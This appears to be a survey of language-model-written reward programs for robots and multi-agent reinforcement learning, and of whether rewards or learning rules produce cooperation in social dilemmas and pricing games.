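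Proponents argue that a description in words preserves more of what the designer means than a hand-coded reward does. "Collaborate efficiently" covers dividing the work, handing things over smoothly and recovering from mistakes. The phrase applies to 20 robots as well as two, whereas an engineer might have to retune the weights in a hand-coded reward when the number of robots changes. A language model can also revise the reward as the agents' behaviour changes, and people who can't program can read a description and object to it.

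Su and colleagues concede that direct multi-agent demonstrations "remain limited" and that most of their evidence comes from single agents. They propose five experiments, including one comparing language-model rewards with expert-written ones on multi-agent tasks, but report no results. For the near future, they expect language models to draft rewards that engineers then refine, a more modest claim than the one in their title.

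They also write that agents will coordinate through an understanding of language instead of engineered numbers. This doesn't describe agents trained on a reward that a language model wrote, because those agents never see the description and learn only from the numbers the program produces. Something still has to turn the description into reward weights, and the proposal gives that job to a model. Su and colleagues treat systems whose agents are themselves language models as a separate approach.

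### From a description to a reward program

Most of these systems follow a loop that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, developed for single robots:

1. The designer supplies a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's code that define what a reward can refer to, such as positions and speeds.
2. The language model writes a batch of candidate reward functions.
3. A standard learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each candidate.
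4. A fixed measure, the fitness function, scores every trained policy, for example by how often it completes the task.
5. The language model receives the best candidate, its score and a summary of how each reward term changed during training.
6. The model writes a new batch based on that candidate, and the loop repeats.

If $A(R)$ is the policy that training with reward $R$ produces, and $F$ is the fitness function, the loop searches for

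$$R^{*} = \arg\max_R F\big(A(R)\big)$$

Writing candidate programs in batches helps because many of them don't run. If each program independently has a 90 per cent chance of failing to run, a batch of 16 contains at least one that runs with probability $1 - 0.9^{16} \approx 0.81$. Ma and colleagues found at least one program that ran in the first batch for every task they tried.

The model can use the summary of reward terms to decide which terms to change. A success rate of zero doesn't show what went wrong, but a term that stayed flat throughout training may need a larger weight or a different formula. When Ma and colleagues left out the summary and supplied only the fitness scores, average performance on nine of their tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

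Automatic reward search is older than language models. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces it to work from 2010, including an evolutionary search over reward programs. Such flexible searches needed many evaluations, but a language model can use its programming knowledge to propose more promising changes to the reward.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka with GPT-4 on 29 simulated tasks. For each task, they ran five searches of five rounds, with 16 reward programs per round, or up to 400 training runs. They report that Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83 per cent of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52 per cent. In their more detailed results, Eureka matched or exceeded the human level on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in the other. That is also 83 per cent of the tasks, so the figure they report for outperforming experts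 may include ties.

The experts had an advantage because the learning settings had been tuned for the human-written rewards, but Eureka could try hundreds of programs per task. On a selection of tasks, Eureka did better still when its search started from the human-written reward, even if that reward was poor. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them into a reward.

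### Overcooked with written incentives

Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, applied a similar loop to pairs of agents in four *Overcooked* kitchens. Both cooks received the usual 20 for each soup. A program written by the language model added a separate reward for each cook at every step:

$$\tilde r_{t,i} = r_{\text{sparse},t} + \lambda\, r^{(p)}_{t,i}$$

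Here $r_{\text{sparse},t}$ is the reward for soup, $r^{(p)}_{t,i}$ is the extra reward program $p$ gives cook $i$, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight. The system rejected programs that behaved unpredictably and limited how large the extra rewards could be. It then trained a new pair of agents on each remaining program. Each kitchen had two rounds of four programs. The system ranked the programs only by the soup reward that the trained agents earned, so a program couldn't rank higher just by giving larger extra rewards.

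| Kitchen | Soup reward only | Best program, round 1 | Best program, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

The gains were largest in the two kitchens where agents rarely succeed by chance. In Forced Coordination, the cooks can't reach everything they need and have to pass ingredients to each other. In Coordination Ring, they share a circular corridor and easily block it. The figure of 13 for Coordination Ring is doubtful, because the paper also reports an average of 0.15 deliveries there, which would be worth only 3.

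The language model also received information about how the extra rewards affected the pair. One such measure was the imbalance between the cooks. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the total extra rewards that the two cooks receive, it is approximately

$$\frac{|S_1 - S_2|}{|S_1| + |S_2|}$$

The imbalance is 0 when the totals are 5 and 5, and 0.8 when they are 9 and 1. In Forced Coordination, a program that rewards only the cook at the pot gives the other cook little to learn from. The imbalance there fell considerably between rounds. Urgun and Gungor don't report a search without these measures, so it is unclear how much they helped.

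The baseline is weak because its agents received no reward for intermediate steps. The results therefore show that the model's extra terms were better than none, but not whether the model writes better terms than a person would. The published spreads describe differences between test games, not between training runs. Keeping the best of four programs in each round can make a method look better than it is.

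A reward written by a language model would save more work if designers could reuse it. *GARDEN* (2026) tests whether they can by developing one reward and applying it to related scenarios that the language model didn't see during development. The model could inspect the environment's code, training records and the agents' behaviour, and try out drafts in short training runs. In two new *Overcooked* kitchens, the reward raised returns by 58.2 and 52.5 per cent over the default rewards. In two simulated combat scenarios, it raised the average win rate from 51.0 to 89.9 per cent. These results are better evidence than a separate search in every kitchen would provide, but they cover only closely related scenarios.

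### A coach for two robots

*CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025) combines rewards written by a language model with a training schedule. The language model divides a task into stages, such as approaching, gripping and lifting a pot, and writes a reward for each. A vision-language model, which can process images as well as text, then evaluates snapshots and measurements of the trained robots. If it labels the result a failure, it generates advice for rewriting the reward. Otherwise, training moves to the next stage.

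In one attempt, two robot arms didn't lift a pot to the required height of 5 centimetres. The advice was to put more weight on lifting and less on balance, and to stop squaring the height. If the height is in metres, this raised the reward for lifting the pot that far from $80 \times 0.05^2 = 0.2$ points to $200 \times 0.05 = 10$. After the change, the arms learned to lift the pot to the required height.

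Choi and colleagues compared CRAFT with other methods on three simulated tasks. Two four-legged robots had to pass through a narrow gate without colliding, or balance a seesaw so that one of them could climb onto a platform. Two arms had to lift a pot and keep it level. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over the best three of five trials:

| Method | Gate | Seesaw | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
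| Reward from the simulator's developers | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| CRAFT's final reward, without stages | 15.0 | 24.7 | 8.0 |
| CurricuLLM: stages, but no revision of rewards | 27.8 | 21.8 | 25.3 |
| Eureka: revision of rewards, but no stages | 83.3 | 15.0 | 41.3 |
| CRAFT | 78.3 | 59.3 | 94.7 |

Unlike the *Overcooked* study, this one includes detailed human-written rewards, and they did very badly. But they had no stages, and CRAFT's own final reward also did poorly without stages. Arms trained on that final reward from the start lifted the pot in 8 per cent of tests, compared with 95 per cent for arms that had worked through the earlier stages first. Agents' earlier training can therefore matter as much as the reward itself.

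Reporting the best three of five trials hides some failures. Only three of CRAFT's five Seesaw trials produced any success, so the average success rate over all five is about 36 per cent. Eureka had only nine training runs per search, to match CRAFT's budget, instead of the usual 80. On real robots, the Gate policy succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts without further training.

People still contributed quite a lot. Choi and colleagues gave the language model an example reward and helper functions, including one that calculates the pot's tilt. They also defined success in the final tests, which for the pot meant lifting it more than 10 centimetres without tilting it more than 30 degrees.

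### Who gets the credit?

CRAFT writes one reward for the whole team and leaves credit assignment to the learning algorithm. *LERO* (2025) describes using language models for credit assignment as a significant research gap. According to *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), nobody has yet extended Eureka, or the similar Text2Reward, to this problem.

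In *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), a language model receives a description of the team's goal and ranks what happened from each agent's point of view. The method then fits a separate potential-based reward for each agent to these rankings. Urgun and Gungor's programs also reward each cook separately, but their system tests a program only by the pair's total score. A program can pass this test even if it often rewards the wrong cook, as long as the pair learns to deliver soup.

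Agents could also learn their own extra rewards without a language model. Akella (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, tried this with three agents that had to cover three landmarks without colliding. Each agent trained a small neural network that added to its usual reward. These agents averaged −24.20, about the same as independent learners without the network (−23.19). Agents trained with MAPPO, a method that lets them use information about the whole team during training, averaged +1.92. Akella concludes that better individual rewards can't replace central coordination.

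A limit of this kind is plausible, because a difference reward measures what one robot adds to the team's score, which a reward that ignores the other robots can't do. But the experiment is weak evidence. It covers one environment with three training runs per method, and the comparison with MAPPO doesn't make sense as reported. The environment only subtracts distances and collision penalties, so its own reward can't be positive, and MAPPO's score must include hand-written bonuses. MAPPO's agents also covered the fewest landmarks, 0.27 on average compared with 0.89 and 0.96. Akella attributes the failure partly to agents not knowing each other's positions, although the paper lists relative positions among their observations.

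The results suggest only that the learned rewards brought no measurable benefit in this one task. ARMS, by comparison, checks its learned reward against the original one, and the *Overcooked* search discards programs that don't improve the team's score.

### Reaching the goal the wrong way

Even a reliable success rate can miss part of what the designer asked for. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid robot that has to stand behind a package and push it to a target while keeping contact with it. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package, and the benchmark counted this as a success because the package reached the target.

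Eureka's feedback consists of success rates and statistics about the reward terms, which can look the same for a push and a throw. Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) adds video. It divides the instruction into subtasks, and a vision-language model scores each trained policy on each subtask and describes what went wrong. RDA keeps the reward whose policy has the highest average score and uses the descriptions to revise it.

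In one round, the humanoid leaned its body against the package instead of using both hands. The revised program multiplied the reward for moving the package by the smaller of the two hands' contact values. If one hand has a contact value of 1 and the other 0, pushing earns nothing from that term because the smaller value is 0, whereas the average would be 0.5.

The researchers compared the methods on 12 tasks with a robot arm at a table and four longer tasks with a humanoid. All tasks involved a single robot. Success means that the benchmark's own test was passed, and alignment is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well videos of the behaviour match the instruction:

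| Tasks | Method | Success | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Table | RDA | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.42 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions better than the other method but succeeded less often. Human-written rewards did much worse than both. In the package task, RDA reached full success early in the search, when its alignment rating was only 0.30. Further rounds raised the rating to 0.68. If the search had been scored only on success, there would have been nothing left to improve after the early rounds.

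The alignment ratings need some caution because GPT-5 selected RDA's rewards by judging videos, and GPT-4.1 then rated the results in a similar way. Unlike Eureka, RDA therefore searches for almost the same quality that the test measures. The example of the thrown package doesn't depend on these ratings, since throwing clearly violates an instruction to push.

### Who chooses the measure?

These systems write reward terms and try out different weights, two jobs that used to take engineers a long time. They do both well enough that a language model is a sensible first choice, at least in a simulator where many training runs are practical. But the search only finds rewards that do well on the measure $F$, without testing whether $F$ is the right measure. If $F$ counts both throwing and pushing as success, the search may produce a reward that teaches whichever is easier to learn.

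People chose that measure in most of these experiments. Eureka used scores that came with the benchmarks, Urgun and Gungor used the reward for soup, and *GARDEN* kept its rule for selecting the final reward fixed. CRAFT and RDA leave more of the judgement to models. People supply the overall instruction, but models write the subtask descriptions and check the behaviour against them. In 35 checks of CRAFT's final tasks, the vision-language model wrongly rejected five of the 12 successful policies, though it never accepted a failed one.

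With a group of agents, we must also choose how $F$ combines their outcomes. Suppose one reward leads two agents to outcomes worth 10 and 0, and another leads them to 4 and 4. The first reward is better if $F$ is the total, and the second is better if $F$ is the worse-off agent's outcome. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) reports this kind of effect in a system that searches for agents' programs instead of rewards. When the researchers changed the measure of group welfare, the search found different forms of cooperation.

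A clearer description can help, but ordinary language is ambiguous. Su and colleagues note that an instruction to cooperate could mean sharing resources, staying out of the way or actively helping, and that different models may write different rewards for it. People can also give feedback during the search. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a humanoid's running style, and the revised reward produced a slower but steadier runner. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred this runner to the one from the automatic search.

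The two cars on the narrow road show how the language model's knowledge can get lost. If the description mentions France, the model may well write a bonus for keeping right. But if $F$ counts only safe passes, a program that rewards keeping left scores just as well, so the search does not favor the one that matches French drivers. The designer has to include the convention in the measure, or test the cars with drivers who already follow it.

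## When interests conflict: is it the reward or the learning rule?

The two cars on the narrow road have identical interests, but the agents in the prisoner's dilemma do not. Each gains by betraying the other (defecting), and agents that learn independently usually both end up defecting. A designer can change the rewards so that each agent benefits when the other does well, or keep the rewards and change the learning rule so that each agent takes into account how its behaviour affects what the other learns. Both approaches have produced cooperation in experiments, but which one can work depends on the game.

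### Two games with an adjustable weight

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied agents whose reward includes the other agent's payoff. If $r_i$ is an agent's own payoff and $r_j$ is the other's, agent $i$ receives

$$U_i = (1-w)\,r_i + w\,r_j$$

At $w = 0$ the agent counts only its own payoff, and at $w = 0.5$ it weights both payoffs equally. The "team spirit" parameter in OpenAI Five mixed rewards in a similar way, but among teammates who already shared a goal.

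Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. With the weight included, an agent's reward is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | $5w$ |
| **Agent defects** | $5(1-w)$ | 1 |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when $3 > 5(1-w)$, which means $w > 0.4$. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when $5w > 1$, which means $w > 0.2$.

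| Weight $w$ | Best reply to cooperation | Best reply to defection | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Defect | Defect | Both defect |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Defect | Cooperate | One exploits the other, or both randomise |
| Above 0.4 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Both cooperate |

In the middle range, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so a moderate amount of concern for the other agent can produce stable exploitation. If both randomise, each cooperates with probability $5w - 1$. At $w = 0.3$ that probability is one half, and the average payoff is 2.25, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation.

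An agent gains 2 by exploiting a cooperator and loses 1 by cooperating with a defector. The two thresholds, 0.4 and 0.2, are these amounts divided by 5, the gap between the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited. Multiplying every payoff by ten therefore leaves both thresholds unchanged.

The stag hunt is a different kind of problem. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who goes for the stag alone gets 0. Suppose an agent expects the other to hunt stag with probability $p$. Hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare if

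$$4p + 3w(1-p) \ge 3(1-w)p + 3(1-p)$$

which simplifies to $p \ge 0.75(1-w)$. A selfish agent has to be 75 per cent sure of its partner, but an agent with $w = 0.5$ needs only 37.5 per cent. Both hunting hare remains an equilibrium at every weight below 1, because an agent that is certain its partner will hunt hare still does better by hunting hare too.

The weight changes how often learning ends there. Suppose both agents start with random expectations, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and revise them after each round. Two selfish agents both start above the threshold only 6 per cent of the time, and both start below it 56 per cent of the time. At $w = 0.5$, these figures become 39 and 14 per cent. When one agent starts above the threshold and the other below, the result depends on whose expectations move faster.

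Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that the range of starting points that lead to the good equilibrium grows with either agent's weight. In their two-player experiments, one agent with $w = 0.5$ helped almost as much as two, so an agent can increase its own long-run payoff by caring about its partner. With five players, one such agent at the centre of a star-shaped network could make a large difference, but when every agent played with every other, even several sometimes didn't help.

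In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a single agent with $w = 0.5$ cooperates with a selfish partner and gets 0 every time. If the agents play only once, no learning rule that finds best replies can get two selfish agents to cooperate, because defecting is the best reply to either move. In the stag hunt, the good outcome is already an equilibrium, so the designer can reach it by changing either the rewards or the learning rule.

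### When agents must learn how to cooperate

In both games, cooperating takes a single action. In most Markov games, an agent first has to learn how to cooperate, which may be harder or easier than learning to defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated this with pairs of independent Deep Q-Networks in two games on a grid.

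In Gathering, each player gets a reward of 1 for every apple it collects. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a while. Hitting the other player earns no reward, but removing it leaves more apples for the attacker. After 40 million training steps, agents attacked often when apples were scarce or hits removed a player for a long time, and less often when apples were plentiful.

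In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one catches it, every wolf nearby receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more as the extra reward for both being there grew. Some learned to meet first and then hunt, and others found the prey and waited for their partner.

Leibo and colleagues then measured the payoffs when aggressive policies played against peaceful ones in Gathering, and lone policies against cooperative ones in Wolfpack. Although both games contained prisoner's dilemmas, a larger neural network made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Defecting is the harder skill in Gathering because it requires aiming at a moving rival, whereas cooperating is harder in Wolfpack because it requires coordinating with a partner.

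Storing more past experience for training reduced defection in both games, and a higher discount factor increased it. The discount factor result is weaker evidence about the learning rule, because changing the discount factor changes the return that agents try to maximise. Network size and stored experience change only how the agents learn, so their effects support the view that learning matters even when the rewards stay the same.

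### Envy and guilt

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) adapted a reward from behavioural economics, in which agents dislike unequal outcomes. With $N$ agents, agent $i$ receives

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

Here $e_i$ is a running total of agent $i$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less. The term with $\alpha$ penalises having less than others, which the researchers compare to envy. The term with $\beta$ penalises having more, which they compare to guilt. Their best results came from $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$. If one of five agents has a total of 10 and the others have 0, the guilt term subtracts 0.5 from that agent's reward, and the envy term subtracts 12.5 from the reward of each of the others.

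The researchers used groups of five agents in two games where each apple gives a reward of 1. In Cleanup, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clean a polluted water source. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both games, an agent can fine another, which subtracts 1 from its own reward and 50 from the other agent's.

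Agents without the extra terms failed to cooperate in either game. Five guilty agents solved Cleanup, with two of them regularly cleaning. Guilt helped only slightly in Harvest, but a single envious agent was enough to make harvesting sustainable there, because it fined agents that took too much. The group lost much reward to these fines. Envy did not help in Cleanup, where a fine may stop an agent from taking apples but doesn't teach it to clean.

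The new rewards helped partly by making the problem easier to learn, not only by making cooperation more profitable. The harm from overharvesting takes a long time to appear, and an immediate guilt or envy penalty helps an agent connect that harm with its cause. When the researchers delivered the penalty later, its benefit disappeared.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, guilt reduces the payoff for exploiting a cooperator to $5 - 5\beta$, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when $\beta > 0.4$. Envy only makes being exploited worse, so defection remains the best reply to defection. With enough guilt, the agents therefore face a stag hunt. Hughes and colleagues concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt worked only when most of the group had it.

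### Altruists who leave the work to others

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents different attitudes towards sharing. They used social value orientation, a measure from psychology that expresses a preferred split of rewards as an angle. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, the actual split is

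$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

and the agent receives $r_i - k\,|\theta^{*}_i - \theta|$, where $\theta^{*}_i$ is its preferred angle and $k$ is the size of the penalty. An agent at 0° prefers to have everything itself, one at 45° prefers equal shares, and one at 90° prefers the others to have everything.

The researchers trained populations of 30 agents and drew groups of five from them to play Cleanup and a version of Harvest. The equality score runs from 0 (one agent gets everything) to 1 (all agents get the same).

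| Population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The agents at 45° failed at Cleanup, although agents with $w = 0.5$ always cooperate in the simple prisoner's dilemma. One reason may be that the angle measures only how the agents divide the reward, so it is 45° both when everyone gets 1 and when everyone gets 10. The pure altruists collected far more, but a few of them received most of it. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but some had to eat them, and a few agents specialised in eating.

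McKee and colleagues conclude that diverse populations produce more widely useful policies. The evidence for diversity itself is weaker than it appears in the table, because there was no population with every agent at 75°. The mixed population might have done well simply because 75° is a better average than 90°. At 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, mixing made little difference. The researchers also chose $k$ by testing groups of pure altruists, and other populations might have done better with another value.

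### Moral theories as rewards

A designer can also turn a moral theory into a reward. A utilitarian reward gives each agent the sum of both payoffs, which in the prisoner's dilemma is 6 for mutual cooperation, 5 if one agent exploits the other and 2 for mutual defection. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other agent does. This reward is twice the reward at $w = 0.5$.

A moral rule against betraying cooperators could be a penalty for defecting when the other agent cooperates. Any penalty above 2 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. But two agents that defect against each other don't break the rule, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The choice of moral theory therefore affects whether reaching mutual cooperation still depends on the learning rule. Researchers could also use either reward to train a language model whose answers count as moves.

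### Incentives when the rewards change

Some of these terms suit only one scale of reward. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the angle in McKee and colleagues' formula stays the same, so the penalty loses most of its influence. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem for agents that reward and penalise each other.

An earlier method, MATE, has agents exchange tokens worth a fixed amount $x$. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the exchange raises the payoff of mutual cooperators to $3 + 2x$ each. When one agent exploits a cooperator, it loses $x$ and the cooperator gains $x$. Cooperating is then at least as good as defecting, whatever the other agent does, if $3 + 2x \ge 5 - x$ and $x \ge 1$, so a token worth 1 is enough. If all payoffs grow tenfold, the token has to be worth 10, although the dilemma is otherwise the same.

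Altmann and colleagues' method, DRIVE, replaces the token with a difference in rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference, which is used to adjust both agents' rewards. Suppose agent A keeps exploiting agent B. If A reports 5 and B's recent average is 0, the difference is −5, so A's reward falls to 0 and B's rises to 5. If both cooperate or both defect, the difference is zero and their rewards stay the same.

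In this simple game, the agents get the same rewards as they would at $w = 1$, where each receives only the other's payoff. Cooperation therefore dominates, and it still does if a designer multiplies all payoffs by the same positive number or adds the same amount to each.

The researchers trained agents on a repeated prisoner's dilemma and three larger games, with 20 runs per method. When the rewards were left unchanged, DRIVE and MATE cooperated about equally well in the larger games. They then changed the rewards during training, for example by shrinking them to about 2 per cent of their original size. MATE's cooperation fell in most cases, sometimes below that of independent learners. DRIVE's cooperation was largely unaffected, apart from brief dips when one of the changes brought rewards close to zero.

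The comparison with inequity aversion is less convincing. Altmann and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$, the value from Hughes and colleagues, in every game. In a single round of their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if $\beta$ exceeds one third, so the method was unlikely to produce cooperation there even before the rewards changed. DRIVE also has no effect if no agents take part, and it relies on honest reports, since a neighbour that sends false differences can impose unjustified penalties.

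### Cooperation without changing the rewards

Selfish agents can sustain cooperation if they meet repeatedly and remember what happened. Tit-for-tat is a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. Against it, an agent that always cooperates in the game above earns 3 per round. An agent that always defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round, and an agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 5 and 0 in turn. Cooperating is at least as good as both if

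$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge 5 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3}{1-\gamma} \ge \frac{5}{1-\gamma^2}$$

The first condition requires $\gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$ and the second $\gamma \ge \tfrac{2}{3}$, so when the discount factor is at least two-thirds, two agents that play tit-for-tat are in equilibrium without any change to their rewards. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, and ordinary independent learners usually settle on always defecting.

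*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed LOLA, a learning rule with which an agent tries to influence what the other agent learns. In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. If agent 2's cooperation makes agent 1 more likely by $c$ to cooperate in the next round, agent 2 gains about $2\gamma c$ from that round, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.96$, the value the researchers used, this gain exceeds the immediate loss of 1 if $c$ is above about 0.52.

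An independent learner treats agent 2's policy as fixed, so it doesn't see that reciprocating would teach agent 2 to cooperate. LOLA includes this effect. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies and $V^1$ and $V^2$ their expected returns. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is about to take an ordinary learning step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2(\theta^1,\theta^2)$$

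Agent 1 tries to maximise its return after that step, $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$. For small steps, the resulting update is

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\,\nabla_{\theta^1}V^1 + \delta\eta\left(\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$$

where $\delta$ is agent 1's own step size. The middle term is ordinary learning. In the last term, $\nabla_{\theta^1}\nabla_{\theta^2}V^2$ describes how a change in agent 1's policy alters the direction in which agent 2 learns, and $\nabla_{\theta^2}V^1$ describes how much agent 1 benefits from changes in agent 2's policy.

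Across 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat. Pairs of independent learners averaged −1.98, which is almost constant defection. A further experiment paired different learning rules:

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 1's average | Agent 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Independent | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Independent | −1.28 | −1.54 |
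| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

An agent does better with LOLA whichever rule the other agent uses. A selfish designer choosing between these two rules would therefore pick LOLA, which leads to cooperation. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) takes LOLA as proof that self-interested agents can reach socially good outcomes in this game with the right learning rule.

LOLA, however, needs the other agent's rewards to calculate $V^2$, and its basic version also uses the other agent's policy parameters. In a game where two agents can collect coins of either agent's colour, LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time. This fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate each other's policies from observed behaviour. *COLA* (2022) criticises LOLA for assuming that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when two LOLA agents play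 each other.

Advantage Alignment, a 2025 method by Duque and colleagues, works with more than two agents. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives its central formula. An action's advantage, $A$, is how much better it is than the agent's average in that situation. The method replaces agent $i$'s advantage with

$$A^i_t + b\gamma\sum_{j \ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^i_k\Big)A^j_t$$

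where $b$ sets the strength of the effect. If agent $i$ has recently done better than expected, the sum in brackets is positive, and the agent learns to favour actions that also help the others. If it has done worse than expected, it learns to favour actions that hurt them. The learning rule thus acts like a weight $w$ that rises and falls with the agent's recent fortunes, and can even become negative. At this point, the line between changing the reward and changing the learning rule is partly a matter of notation.

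Influencing another agent's learning doesn't have to benefit that agent. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) extended the idea to language models playing repeated games. The shaping models steered others towards mutually beneficial outcomes in a stag hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and other competitive games, they steered opponents towards outcomes that maximised the shaping models' own payoff. LOLA's good results depend partly on each agent being able to influence the other.

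### Prices above the competitive level

Pricing programs can appear to cooperate without any change to their rewards, and this cooperation harms customers. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning sellers, each rewarded only with its own profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs. In every round, each seller chose one of 15 prices, knowing only the two prices from the round before. With a unit cost of 1, the equilibrium price for a single round is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93. The trained sellers' prices ended up about two-thirds of the way from the equilibrium price to the monopoly price.

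Calvano and colleagues attributed the high prices to punishment. When they forced one seller to undercut the other for one round, its rival also cut its price, and then both returned to their old prices. This resembles tit-for-tat, and would mean that high prices were an equilibrium the rewards already allowed.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed this pattern, then froze the policies to test the explanation. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, a forced price increase led to the same price cuts as undercutting did. They then calculated each seller's best response to its partner's frozen policy. This response raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average, and in all but one pair at least one seller could have gained from it. When they paired sellers from different training runs, the rise above the equilibrium price shrank by 80 per cent. They conclude that high prices survive because the sellers never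 try the profitable deviations.

If this is right, most of these pairs had not reached an equilibrium, and the high prices came from how the sellers learned. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their runs reached an equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, so part of the disagreement is about how to test for an equilibrium.

Other studies also point to the learning rule. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a comparison in which sellers reached competitive prices when they learned what every possible price would have earned, but higher prices when they learned only from the prices they had charged. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found that much simpler pricing methods, which have no way to punish, can also lead to high prices. Including the other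 seller's profit in the reward would make customers worse off, since two sellers with $w = 0.5$ would maximise their joint profit.

It is unclear how far these results apply to real markets. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which enough random exploration prevented Q-learning sellers from colluding, and finds little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) notes that most studies cover only two sellers, while theory and laboratory experiments suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows. It also cites evidence from German petrol stations, where margins rose after both firms in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This suggests that the software affects competition, but it doesn't show which learning rule is responsible.

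### An experiment to separate the explanations

A good test would vary the reward and the learning rule independently in the same game. Leibo and colleagues came close when they varied the team bonus and network size in Wolfpack, but all their agents used the same kind of learning. Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with LOLA, but copied LOLA's results from earlier papers instead of training the agents again.

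The repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 would be a suitable game. Researchers could give the agents weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 and train them either independently or with LOLA. In half the runs, the agents would remember the previous round. After training, the researchers would freeze every policy, calculate each agent's best response under the rewards it trained on, and pair agents from different runs.

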